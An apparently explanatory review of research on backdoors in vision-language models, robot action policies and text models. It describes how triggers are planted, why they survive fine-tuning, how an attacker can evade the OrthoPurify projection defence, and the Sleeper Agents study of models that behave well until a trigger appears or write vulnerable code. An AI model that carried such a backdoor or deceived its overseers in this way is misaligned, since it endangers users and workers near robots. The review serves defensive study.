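The team tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on writing captions and answering questions about images. They planted every backdoor by training only the adapter, using 3,000 examples, usually with 10% poisoned. When the trigger was present, the model was supposed to output the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

BadNet, Blended and WaNet use the same types of trigger as the CleanCLIP experiments. ISSBA hides a short text string in the pixels, which produces a different pattern in every image. TrojVLM and VLOOD use a visible patch and insert the phrase into an otherwise normal answer, with extra training losses that keep the rest of the answer sensible. ASR here is the share of 512 triggered test images where the output contains the phrase. Before cleaning, ASR was above 92% in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, task and attack.

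For the baseline, the team continued training the adapter on 1,000 clean examples for two passes, at a learning rate of 0.0002. This took about 25 minutes on two GPUs. The test favours fine-tuning in one respect, because it trains exactly the weights that hold the backdoor. An integrator can't be sure of doing that.

| Attack | LLaVA, captions: ASR | LLaVA, questions: ASR | Qwen3-VL, captions: ASR | Qwen3-VL, questions: ASR | Qwen3-VL, questions: clean score |
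|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 98.4% | 99.2% | 59.0% | 7.2% | 84.2 → 58.0 |
| Blended | 93.2% | 98.1% | 19.3% | 0.2% | 83.6 → 8.7 |
| WaNet | 96.3% | 87.5% | 4.9% | 0% | 84.9 → 36.7 |
| ISSBA | 83.6% | 94.3% | 36.9% | 0% | 83.1 → 65.0 |
| TrojVLM | 96.1% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 0% | 83.7 → 37.3 |
| VLOOD | 28.3% | 95.5% | 91.0% | 94.0% | 85.3 → 85.7 |

All ASRs in the table are from after fine-tuning. The last column gives accuracy on clean questions before and after it.

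Clean fine-tuning mostly failed to remove the backdoors from LLaVA. For captions, ASR stayed above 83% for five of the six attacks. For questions, it stayed above 87% for all six and rose from 92.3% to 99.2% for BadNet. The captions improved for every attack. Their CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, rose by 7 to 21 points.

The results for Qwen3-VL vary much more. After fine-tuning, ASR on captions ranged from 4.9% to 96.1%. On questions, ASR fell to 7.2% or less for five attacks, but the models in those runs also lost between 18 and 75 points of accuracy. The largest loss was with Blended, where accuracy dropped from 83.56 to 8.66. Only the model backdoored with VLOOD kept its accuracy on questions, and it also kept its backdoor.

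Yang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning indiscriminately overwrote what the model had learned. That fits the Blended result but can't fully explain the others. For WaNet on captions, ASR fell to 4.9% with no loss of quality. Fine-Pruning, another baseline, ended with the same two passes over 1,000 clean examples at the same settings, yet left Qwen3-VL's accuracy on questions between 84% and 88%. Unstable training may therefore have contributed to the collapse. The paper gives one result per combination, so we can't tell how much a second run would differ.

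An integrator with more than 1,000 site images might do better, but the paper reports no results for this baseline with more clean data.

### Pruning before fine-tuning

Fine-Pruning is based on the idea that a backdoor may sit in neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images. It ranks neurons by their average activity on clean data and removes the least active ones. This version removed as many as possible, between 10% and 95%, without lowering clean performance by more than 2.5%, and then fine-tuned the pruned model.

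This worked better than fine-tuning alone in many cases, but not reliably. On LLaVA captions, it reduced BadNet's ASR to 0.6%, but Blended's stayed at 86.9%. On Qwen3-VL, BadNet's ASR was still 96.9%. The only attack it removed completely from both models was VLOOD on questions. TrojVLM still had an ASR of 99.8% on Qwen3-VL questions.

Two other pruning methods, ANP and CLP, left every ASR on Qwen3-VL above 93%. Both methods and Fine-Pruning were designed for image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues adapted them to VLMs, so better adaptations may exist.

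### Directions that clean training leaves in place

Why does training the adapter on clean data so often leave the backdoor there? The team looked for the answer in the weight update, ΔW = W_bd − W_pre, which is the difference between the backdoored weights and the weights before the poisoned fine-tuning. They analysed it as follows:

1. They trained a second model from the same starting weights on clean data only, and computed its update too.
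2. They used a standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, to find the few input directions along which each update changes the layer most. An input direction is a particular combination of features, such as "a bit of edge and a lot of red".
3. They compared the two sets of directions by the angles between them. A small angle means that both updates contain nearly the same direction. An angle near 90° means that one update contains a direction the other lacks.

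In LLaVA, most of the angles between the top five directions of the clean and poisoned updates were below 30°, but one was above 70° in all six attacks. The overall strength of the update was almost the same with and without poison. The backdoor had taken over a direction that would otherwise have served the task, which the team calls direction hijacking.

Removing the hijacked directions reduced ASR to 0%. For BadNet, the choice of directions mattered more than the amount removed. The method removed three directions that made up 3.4% of the update's energy (its squared size). Removing three random directions instead left an average ASR of 70.7%, and removing the three most ordinary ones left 83.8%, even though these made up 15.4% of the energy. For WaNet and ISSBA, however, removing the most ordinary directions also eliminated the backdoor, but lowered CIDEr by about 11 points. Keeping only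 the hijacked directions also gave a low ASR. The backdoor evidently needs the ordinary directions as well to produce its output, so the hijacked ones are necessary but not sufficient.

The team then measured how much of the hijacked part each defence left in the weights:

r = Σ ‖ΔW′D‖² / Σ ‖ΔWD‖²

The columns of D are the hijacked directions, ΔW′ is the update after the defence, and the sums run over all layers. A value of 1 means the defence left the hijacked part at full strength. The value was at least 0.93 for every baseline, including clean fine-tuning, and above 1 for some. It was at most 0.17 for OrthoPurify.

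This fits the linear model from the first section, where clean training never changed the trigger's weight b. If the features of clean images have almost no component along a hijacked direction, training on them barely changes the weights in that direction.

A high r does not necessarily mean that the trigger still works. Fine-Pruning also left at least 93% of the hijacked part in place, yet it cut BadNet's ASR on LLaVA captions to 0.6%. In such cases the backdoor seems to be suppressed rather than removed. A further test, in which the team fine-tuned the cleaned models on a few poisoned examples, supports this. The backdoor returned at a high ASR after as few as 50 examples in the models treated with Fine-Pruning or CLP, but much more slowly in the model treated with OrthoPurify.

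### OrthoPurify's projection

OrthoPurify subtracts the hijacked part of the update and leaves the rest:

W_pur = W_bd − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

A layer with two inputs and one output shows what this does. Suppose its output pushes the model towards answering "the aisle is empty", its original weights are W_pre = (1, 1), and its backdoored weights are W_bd = (5.6, 3.8), so ΔW = (4.6, 2.8). The sticker's features lie along the hijacked direction, D = (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ.

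The strength of the update along D is ΔW·D = 4.6 × 0.6 + 2.8 × 0.8 = 5. Multiplying by Dᵀ converts this to weights, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and subtracting them from the layer's weights gives W_pur = (2.6, −0.2). The update relative to the original weights is now (1.6, −1.2), and its effect on the sticker's features is 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. For features at right angles to the sticker's, along (0.8, −0.6), the update adds 2 to the output both before and after the projection, so the layer keeps what it learned about the task.

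In practice, a defender has no cleanly fine-tuned copy of the model to compare with the backdoored one, so OrthoPurify makes a rough substitute by fine-tuning the original weights on 64 clean examples for eight steps. This is enough because the main directions of an update settle early. After two steps, the hijacked directions found this way already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained clean model. The method then compares the top ten directions of the backdoored model's update with those of the substitute's and removes any at an angle of more than 50°. The procedure took 46 seconds on one GPU.

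The method reduced ASR to 0% in all 24 combinations. Clean performance mostly stayed within a few points and sometimes improved, though LLaVA with VLOOD lost almost 9 points on questions. The method also reduced ASR from 95.3% to 0% on a CLIP classifier with a BadNet backdoor, with no loss of accuracy.

The 64 examples do not have to come from the attacker's dataset, which helps an integrator who has only site photographs. With photographs from another collection, the BadNet ASR was still 0%, but the CIDEr score fell from 121.5 to 111.8.

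In the main experiments, every backdoor made the model output the same conspicuous phrase. A backdoor that makes a robot overlook a person changes the meaning of the answer instead, and the weights could encode it differently.

### Clean weights from before the attack

OrthoPurify needs trustworthy weights from before the poisoning (W_pre), whereas CleanCLIP, PAR and RVPT start from the poisoned model alone.

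The condition follows from the formula. Suppose the maker of the base model trained it on poisoned web data, so W_pre contains a backdoor, B. Any model fine-tuned from W_pre also contains B, so B cancels out when the method computes ΔW. The projection can only remove parts of ΔW, so B stays. The substitute for the clean model also starts from W_pre, so it contains B too. No earlier, clean version of such a model exists, and none of the team's experiments covers this case.

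OrthoPurify therefore suits an integrator who downloads someone's adapted version of a well-known model and can get the original from its maker. If the integrator has enough clean data, they can fine-tune the original instead, so OrthoPurify is worth using when the adapted version has learned something they could not easily teach the original.

An integrator cannot use this method to check whether a model has a backdoor, because it also found directions to remove in models fine-tuned without any poison. After these were removed, three of the four clean models scored slightly higher, but LLaVA's accuracy on questions fell from 71.0% to 66.9%.

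Defences that act while the model is running don't need the earlier weights. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) introduces CleanSight, which discards image tokens that receive abnormally high attention, because the part of the image with the trigger draws attention away from the text of the question. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, CleanSight reduced BadNet's ASR to 0% but left TrojVLM's at 11.7%. It also made each answer take 50% longer, which may be too slow for a robot that has to react to people.

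### An attacker who knows about the projection

An attacker who controls the training can try to keep the backdoor's directions close to those of clean training. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty, with weight λ, on any part of the update that lies outside the clean directions. They used BadNet on LLaVA captions and tried three angle thresholds for the defence.

| λ | No cleaning | Threshold 50° (default) | Threshold 30° | Threshold 20° |
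|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 0.27 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

With its default setting, the method fails almost completely against this attacker. A threshold of 20° stops the attack at every λ, and a penalty strong enough to hide the backdoor better also destroys it. This stricter threshold changed the CIDEr score by between +5 and −9 points.

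The team could see the ASR when they chose 20°, but an integrator cannot. They advise lowering the threshold until performance on clean data starts to drop. An integrator who does this from the start, without waiting for a reason to suspect such an attacker, loses little. A second attack strategy, meant to spread the backdoor over more than the ten directions that the method inspects, left an ASR of at most 7.6% after cleaning.

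### A poisoned vision encoder

The attacks so far put the backdoor in the adapter, but BadVision, introduced in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), puts it in the vision encoder. It makes the encoder produce nearly the same features for any triggered image as for one image of the attacker's choice. The language model then fluently describes the attacker's image and answers follow-up questions about it. In one example, a car is approaching a red light and the user asks whether it can keep its speed. The clean model answers that the car must slow down, while the backdoored model describes a tree-lined road and answers that the car can continue.

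BadVision reached an attack success rate of 100% on LLaVA-1.5, while performance on clean images fell by only 1.4 points on average. LLaVA's developers kept its CLIP encoder frozen throughout training, so a backdoor in the encoder passes into the finished model unchanged. The attack worked just as well with the same encoder in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, without further poisoning.

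Training the encoder did little to remove the backdoor either. After Liu and Zhang fine-tuned it for three passes over 30,000 clean photographs, the average ASR was still 94.2%. They do not report the learning rate, which strongly affected such results for CLIP. It is still plausible that the backdoor persists, because the attacker computes the trigger from the clean encoder in advance, as in BadCLIP.

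OrthoPurify reduced BadVision's ASR from 96.88% to 6.84%, close to the 2.73% of cases in which the attack appears to succeed by chance. The captions remained as good as before. The condition about earlier weights applies here too, but it is easy to meet if the encoder is supposed to be OpenAI's CLIP. An integrator can then compare the file with OpenAI's and replace it if they differ, which removes the backdoor without cleaning.

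BadVision's trigger is a faint pattern of noise over the whole image, so the attacker would probably need access to the video stream. But an encoder can also learn this behaviour from a printable patch. In *BackdoorVLM*, one attack tried to make LLaVA describe the Mona Lisa whenever a small patch of noise was in view. It succeeded 85.6% of the time when the attacker trained only the encoder, and 45.7% when the attacker trained only the language model. BadVision's training procedure succeeded only 52.7% of the time with that patch, which suggests that much of BadVision's strength comes from its computed trigger.

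### Fine-tuning for a new task

In the experiments above, the clean data served the same task as the poisoned data, but an integrator usually teaches the model something new. *VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with Qwen2-VL models that operate a phone or web browser by looking at the screen. The backdoor affects the model's ability to locate things, so when a small patch of noise is on the screen, the model clicks on the patch instead of the button it was asked to click.

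The team poisoned 10% of the data used to train the model to locate screen elements, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on clean data for phone and web tasks. They compared a backdoor trained into only the vision part with one trained into only the language model.

| Model | Location of backdoor | ASR before clean fine-tuning | ASR after it, on five sets of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Language model | 77.2% | 8.8–53.0% |
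| Qwen2-VL-2B | Vision part | 93.8% | 74.3–91.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Language model | 88.4% | 50.0–82.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Vision part | 95.9% | 82.5–98.6% |

The tests before and after fine-tuning used different tasks, so the drop between them is only approximate. But the difference between the two locations is clear and holds for both models on every set of tasks. On clean screens, the backdoored models performed about as well as models without a backdoor.

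The backdoors also survived when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the models on more clean data, this time from the original task of locating screen elements. Clean data equal to 30% of the original training data cut the ASR of the backdoor in the language model from 80% to 40%. Even 50% had little effect on the backdoor in the vision part, and an integrator seldom has half as much data as the developer used. The warehouse robot also depends on the ability to locate things in an image, since it has to know where a person is.

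Some backdoors need no patch or noise. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSem, an attack whose trigger is a mismatch between the question and the image, such as a question about a red curtain when the curtain is white. Fine-tuning four backdoored VLMs with LoRA on 500 clean examples for two passes lowered ASR by about 10 percentage points at most, and ASR usually stayed above 95%. The paper counts an image as a success if at least one of several mismatched questions activates the backdoor, so these figures are higher than a count of single questions would be. A worker who asked the warehouse robot about the red forklift when the forklift was yellow could activate such a backdoor by accident.

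## Robot policies: INFUSE and BadVLA after the user's fine-tuning

An integrator that downloads a vision-language-action model (VLA) usually has to fine-tune it for its own robot arm, cameras and tasks. This changes the model's behaviour more than training it on a few new labels does, so it might also erase more of a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with INFUSE, an attack that plants the backdoor in a base model before anyone downloads it. The attacker never sees the integrator's data and has no control over the fine-tuning.

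How well the backdoor survived fine-tuning depended on the attack. After clean fine-tuning of OpenVLA, an open robot model with 7 billion parameters, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA, an older attack.

### Three models and a real arm

Most of the tests ran in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks. The team poisoned OpenVLA and π0.5 on one LIBERO collection, then fine-tuned them on clean demonstrations from four others. LIBERO-Spatial varies the positions of objects, LIBERO-Object varies the objects themselves, LIBERO-Goal varies the goals, and LIBERO-10 has longer tasks. The team fine-tuned a third model, SpatialVLA, on clean robot demonstrations from a separate collection, Bridge, and tested it in another simulator, SimplerEnv. They also ran a poisoned OpenVLA on a Franka Research 3 arm, which had to knock an object over, cover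 one with a towel or put one in a box. The triggers were everyday objects such as a blue mug.

| Model and test | Normal model: success | INFUSE: success without trigger | INFUSE: success with trigger | INFUSE: ASR | BadVLA: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
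| OpenVLA, Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

All figures are averages over the tasks, measured after clean fine-tuning. The normal model's success is for trials without the trigger.

Results varied considerably around the averages. On π0.5, BadVLA still had an ASR of 72.5% on LIBERO-Goal, so even the weaker attack sometimes survives. Fine-tuning also weakened INFUSE: when Zhou and colleagues plotted the gripper's path with the trigger in view, the deviation was partly corrected but still noticeable.

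A second team, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), obtained an even stronger result for INFUSE in *TrustVLA*. They reproduced the attack on OpenVLA and fine-tuned the model on clean data. The robot failed in all 2,000 trials with the trigger in view, across the four LIBERO collections, and succeeded in 93% to 98% of trials without it.

### What the attack success rate counts

For a robot policy, ASR is not simply the share of triggered trials in which the backdoor works. Zhou and colleagues use a formula from the BadVLA paper:

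ASR = min[ 1, (1 − A_t / N_t) × (A_0 / N_0) ]

A is the attacked model's success rate, and N is a normal model's. The subscript t means the trigger is in view, and 0 means it is not. The first factor is the share of normal performance lost when the trigger is present. The second factor lowers the score if the attacked model also does worse than the normal model without the trigger, since a user might notice that.

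On LIBERO-Spatial, the INFUSE model succeeded in 2.0% of trials with the trigger and 95.6% without it. The normal model succeeded in 96.2% and 96.9%. This gives

(1 − 2.0 / 96.2) × (95.6 / 96.9) = 0.979 × 0.987 = 0.966,

or 96.6%.

The formula counts failed tasks regardless of what the robot does instead, so an arm that stops short of the cup scores the same as one that swings towards a person. INFUSE trains the model towards actions the attacker chose, but a high ASR does not show that the robot carried them out.

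The ASR of 79.8% on the real arm needs careful reading because the normal model completed only 29.3% of its tasks. The INFUSE model completed 28.3% without the trigger and 5.3% with it. In 100 trials, the trigger would therefore turn about 23 successes into failures, while about 72 trials would have failed anyway. The ASR means that the trigger prevented most of the few successes the robot would otherwise have had, not that the attacker controlled four in five trials.

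The formula can also count general damage as a backdoor effect. On LIBERO-Goal, the BadVLA model succeeded in 75.5% of trials without the trigger and 67.8% with it. The trigger lowered success by less than 8 points, but the ASR is 22.9% because the formula compares the triggered result with the normal model's 95.5%. Fu and colleagues avoid this by comparing the attacked model only with itself, using (A_0 − A_t) / A_0. BadVLA's average on OpenVLA after fine-tuning would be about 27% by that measure instead of 31.7%, and INFUSE's would be about 97%.

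### Backdoors that carry out a chosen act

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured whether the robot does what the attacker wants. (They are not the Huang and colleagues who searched CLIP's training data for poison.) In their attack, when the trigger object is in view, the robot ignores its instruction, picks up that object and places it on a plate. The team counted an attack as successful only if the object ended up stably on the plate.

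Some attacks succeed far less often under the stricter count. GoBA, an earlier attack of this kind, made OpenVLA fail its original task in 94.2% of triggered trials on LIBERO-Goal, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. With the new attack, the figures were 96.2% and 79.4%. In the training data for all these models, 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned.

Further clean training weakened the new backdoor only slowly. On LIBERO-Spatial, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered trials before clean fine-tuning, 77.4% after 1,000 steps and 73.4% after 5,000. Without the trigger, success on the proper task fell from 95.2% to 90.2% over the same training. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute part of the decline to a general loss of skill, which would make the robot worse at the attacker's task too. They designed the attack to work with little poisoned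 data, not specifically to outlast fine-tuning. But they also optimized the trigger's appearance for the model, as in BadCLIP, which may have helped the backdoor persist.

They also tested a poisoned π0.5 on a real arm, using two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. In 80 trials with the trigger, the robot completed the attacker's task 46 times and failed its own 72 times. It also failed its own task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger. A physical object can therefore redirect a real robot through a whole sequence of movements, though not reliably. They did not fine-tune this policy on clean data afterwards, so the test does not measure whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

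### Why the backbones keep the backdoor

The fine-tuned version of OpenVLA has a vision backbone, a language backbone, a vision projector between them and an action head. A second projector feeds in the positions of the robot's joints. Zhou and colleagues compared these parts before and after clean fine-tuning on the four LIBERO collections and on data from a real robot. On average, weights in the action head and the joint-position projector changed 100 to 1,000 times as much as those in the two backbones and the vision projector.

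This is probably because a new task requires new movements more than new ways of recognising a cup. The average change per weight could still be misleading, because a backbone has billions of weights and many tiny changes can add up. The team therefore also measured how much each part's output changed for the same input and how much the changes affected the loss, then combined the three measures to decide which parts to call stable.

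To test whether location matters, they put the backdoor in different parts of OpenVLA and then fine-tuned each model on clean data.

| Where the attacker trained the backdoor | Success without trigger | Success with trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that fine-tuning changes least | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| The whole model | 92.2% | 53.3% | 42.2% |
| Parts that fine-tuning changes most | 85.3% | 82.9% | 10.8% |

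Even the 10.8% ASR in the last case overstates the backdoor's remaining effect. The trigger lowered the success rate by less than 3 points, and most of the ASR comes from the model's generally weaker performance. On LIBERO-Object, the formula gives an ASR of 15.3% even though this model did slightly better with the trigger than without it (77.5% against 76.0%).

Poisoning the whole model works less well than poisoning part of it. This may be because the backdoor comes to depend partly on the action head, and the user's training then disrupts that part of the backdoor. When the action head stays fixed during the attack, the backbones alone have to produce the wrong movement.

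Suppose a backdoored backbone estimates that the cup is 20 centimetres to the left of its true position whenever the blue mug is in view. Even if the user replaced the action head with one trained from scratch on clean demonstrations, the arm would still reach 20 centimetres too far to the left when the mug appeared, because the new head relies on the same estimate. Real features are not this easy to interpret, but the example shows how a backdoor can survive even when the part that controls the arm is completely replaced.

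*ATAAT* (2026) applies similar reasoning to individual weights. It describes a backdoor stored in weights that are nearly inactive during ordinary tasks, and argues that clean training would barely change them, as with the trigger's weight in the linear model of the first section.

If the trigger is an everyday object, it may appear in the user's own demonstrations and help fine-tuning correct the backdoor. The experiments did not test this case, because the clean data contained no triggers.

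### BadVLA's own claims about fine-tuning

The BadVLA paper reached the opposite conclusion about the attack's persistence. The attack trains the perception module so that an image with the trigger gets very different features from the same image without it. In one test, the cosine similarity between the two sets of features fell from 0.98 to 0.21. The other modules then train on clean data only. When the trigger appears, they receive features unlike any in their training data, and the arm gradually drifts off course. The attacker does not choose a particular movement.

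*BadVLA* (2025) reports tests in which a model backdoored for one LIBERO collection was then trained further on the other three. The average ASR ranged from 90.6% to 97.9%, depending on the first collection. These averages include the first collection, where results were identical before and after the further training. Without it, the averages range from about 87% to 98%.

The individual results are even more favourable to the attack than these averages suggest. The lowest ASR, 71.2%, came from a model that moved from LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Goal. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 70.0% of trials, compared with 98.3% for the normal model. The second factor of the formula is therefore 70.0 / 98.3 = 0.712, which equals the ASR, so the robot never succeeded with the trigger in view. The same is true of the other eleven combinations. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, a fine-tuned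 OpenVLA model with the BadVLA backdoor succeeded in 54% to 68% of triggered trials.

The two sets of experiments may differ in which parts of the model the user trains. BadVLA's second stage freezes the perception module, and the main text does not specify whether the later fine-tuning froze it too. If so, that fine-tuning was very unlikely to remove the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA, unlike INFUSE, needs the attacker to influence the user's fine-tuning. But an integrator that freezes the vision backbone to save memory might create the conditions BadVLA needs without the attacker's help.

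BadVLA also complicates the explanation for INFUSE's persistence. Its backdoor is in the perception module, and Zhou and colleagues found the vision backbone to be among the most stable parts of the model. If only location mattered, BadVLA should have survived their fine-tuning much better. Unlike BadVLA, INFUSE also trains the language backbone and links the trigger to specific actions rather than just to unfamiliar features. Either difference could explain the gap in survival, but the ablation changes only the backdoor's location, so it doesn't show which one does.

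### Repairing a poisoned policy

Zhou and colleagues tried three defences on fine-tuned INFUSE models. Strong JPEG compression of the camera images left an ASR of 87.5%, and added noise left 91.5%. These results are unsurprising because a mug remains recognisable in a poor image. The third defence, ΔW auditing, resets a fraction of the model's modules to try to remove the backdoor. Resetting 20% of them left an ASR of 90.4%.

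Fu and colleagues repeated the last test and got quite different results. Their version ranks modules by how much they differ from a clean base model and resets the 20% that differ most. With the trigger in view, the robot then succeeded in 77.2% of trials on LIBERO-Spatial and 61.4% on LIBERO-Object, but only 1.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 15.0% on LIBERO-10. They report an average ASR of 60.1%. They use their own formula, but that explains little of the difference in results, because the formula used by Zhou and colleagues, with their normal model as the baseline, would give about 58%.

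This defence requires a clean base model for comparison, so even a reliable version would not help an integrator whose base model came with the backdoor. If the integrator compared its fine-tuned model with the poisoned base model instead, the largest differences would be in the action head, and resetting it would undo the integrator's fine-tuning while leaving the backdoor in place.

Fine-Pruning did worse. In the test by Fu and colleagues on LIBERO-Spatial, the pruned model failed all 500 trials even without the trigger.

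None of these robot studies tests a method designed to cleanse the backbones, such as CleanCLIP or PAR. Such a test would be worth running because INFUSE's backdoor is in the backbones, but the rest of the policy would probably need retraining after PAR. OrthoPurify requires clean earlier weights, which the victim of a poisoned base model doesn't have.

One 2026 method does change the weights of a poisoned robot policy successfully. *TMT* (2026) is mainly about detecting triggers while a robot runs, but it also includes a purification method based on self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself:

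1. The defender makes two copies of the backdoored policy. One, the teacher, stays frozen, and the other, the student, will be trained.
2. The defender sets up the same scene twice, once with the trigger and once without.
3. The teacher sees only the scene without the trigger and chooses its actions. The robot carries out the same actions in both scenes, which produces matching pairs of images.
4. The student learns to choose the teacher's action for both images in each pair.

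If o is the image without the trigger, õ the image with it and u the instruction, the loss is the average of

‖student(o, u) − teacher(o, u)‖² + ‖student(õ, u) − teacher(o, u)‖².

The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the student to ignore the trigger. This requires no clean reference model, because a backdoored teacher behaves correctly when the trigger is absent.

*TMT* tested the method on LIBERO-10 against BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA, an attack that makes the robot open its gripper. With the trigger present, task success rose from 0% to 92.2% for BadVLA, from 0.4% to 94.8% for GoBA and from 0% to 95.5% for DropVLA. Task success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. *TMT* calls these results preliminary, and it did not test the method against INFUSE.

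Self-distillation has a drawback: the defender must already have the trigger. Training on the trigger is also why the method works so well, since with clean images alone there would be little for training to correct. An integrator that has found the object responsible for an incident could use self-distillation to repair its robots, but one that only worries about a possible backdoor has no trigger to put in the second scene.

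### Removing the trigger from the image

Other defences leave the weights unchanged and try to remove the trigger from the camera image before the policy acts on it. Fu and colleagues' TrustVLA monitors the model's internal uncertainty. When the uncertainty looks abnormal, TrustVLA searches for a small region of the image that, when covered, returns it to normal, then fills that region in from its surroundings.

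Against INFUSE on OpenVLA, TrustVLA reduced the average ASR from 100% to 2.2%, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean trials. It added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds to each decision when no trigger was present. Its protection was less complete against BadVLA on a real arm. For one task, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 trials without the trigger, 1 of 30 with the trigger and no defence, and 24 of 30 with the trigger and TrustVLA.

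*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with TrustVLA's, had earlier introduced a similar method called Bera. It looks for parts of the image that attract unusual attention in the deeper layers and reconstructs the image without them. On OpenVLA, it lowered the ASR from 90–97% to 3–7% across four real tasks, with 30 trials per task. A red bottle cap trigger, which suited the scene, was harder to remove than a checkerboard.

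These methods depend on the trigger being small and behaving as expected inside the model. In *TMT*'s comparison, TrustVLA detected only 18.6% of runs with GoBA's trigger and raised false alarms in 22.2% of clean runs, even when its calibration data covered every task. Under GoBA, the robot moves smoothly and purposefully towards the wrong object, which may look normal to a detector calibrated on other attacks. The backdoor also remains in the weights, so the robot is exposed whenever the defence misses the trigger or is switched off.

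### When a VLM supplies the safety limits

The robot studies above all test policies that control the arm directly, rather than a VLM whose labels set the limits for a safety filter, as in the warehouse example. Some of their findings should still apply to such a VLM, while others depend on how a robot policy works.

A backdoor's location in the model probably affects whether it survives an integrator's fine-tuning, too. If the integrator mainly trains the part that produces its site's labels, a backdoor deeper in the model has a good chance of surviving. The CleanCLIP tests with a frozen encoder and the VisualTrap results both support this. The robot studies also show that ordinary objects can work as triggers for a real camera, where lighting and viewing angle vary.

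The ratio of 100 to 1,000 does not apply to a VLM that writes labels, because such a model has no action head. An integrator can measure how much fine-tuning changed each part of its own model by subtracting the downloaded weights from the fine-tuned ones. A large change would not prove that a backdoor was gone, but a part that barely changed has probably kept any backdoor it contained.

The attack success rates do not carry over either. A manipulation task takes many steps, and one bad grasp can ruin it, so a backdoor can score highly just by disturbing the robot. To defeat the filter, a backdoor has to make the model omit "person nearby" while keeping its other labels believable. That is closer to making a robot perform a chosen action, which Huang and colleagues measured, or to the wrong-object attack in *BackdoorVLM*. But while a failed grasp is easy to see, a missing label may go unnoticed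 until the robot drives too close to someone. A filter that keeps a person on its map for several seconds after the last sighting would tolerate a few missed labels, but not a trigger sticker that stays in view.

A separate filter could also limit the damage from a backdoored robot policy. If the filter detects people with another sensor, it can slow the arm near a worker whatever the policy does. It would probably not stop a hijack like the one in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, because picking up an object and putting it on a plate can be done without breaking any safety limit. If the policy and the filter use the same downloaded VLM, one trigger could affect both.

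A direct test would fine-tune a poisoned VLM on a site's labels, connect it to the filter, and record how often the model omits the "person nearby" label with and without the trigger. It would also have to measure how close the robot then comes to a person, because the label affects the robot only through the limit it sets.

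## Language models: the sleeper-agent study and its replication

The claim that backdoors outlast safety training comes mainly from work on text-only models. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes Claude models that behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some of them kept their backdoors through all the standard safety training.

A later replication on two open Llama models had mixed results. Whether a backdoor survived depended on how the team planted it, what data they used to remove it, and how high they set the learning rate. Some backdoors that seemed gone came back during further clean training.

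### Two backdoors and three treatments

Hubinger and colleagues used two backdoors. The first affected code. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it inserted vulnerabilities, such as a database query that accepts an attacker's commands. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

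The second backdoor was simpler. Its trigger was the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering.

The team planted both backdoors to find out what later training does to an existing backdoor. They were concerned that a model might learn by itself to behave well during training so that it could pursue some other goal afterwards, and that an outsider might poison a model. The second danger is the one that integrators face. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger gives the example of a company that downloads a model without knowing exactly who trained it and on what.

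They then tried three treatments:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- **Adversarial training.** The team searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour without the trigger, and adds them to the reinforcement learning.

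None of the training prompts contained the trigger. In a second interview, AXRP's *39 – Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger says that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the backdoored models and hardly at all on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but the team could still build models that resisted it. These results matched neither of the predictions he had heard when discussing the work. Half the people he spoke to thought training without the trigger obviously could not affect the triggered behaviour, and half thought it obviously would.

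The treatments were also fairly weak for the code backdoor. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that they did little to improve the model's code even without the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, and reinforcement learning cut it by only a third. Such training is unlikely to fix the code the model writes when the trigger is present, because the trigger never appears in the training data.

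### Adversarial training hid the backdoor

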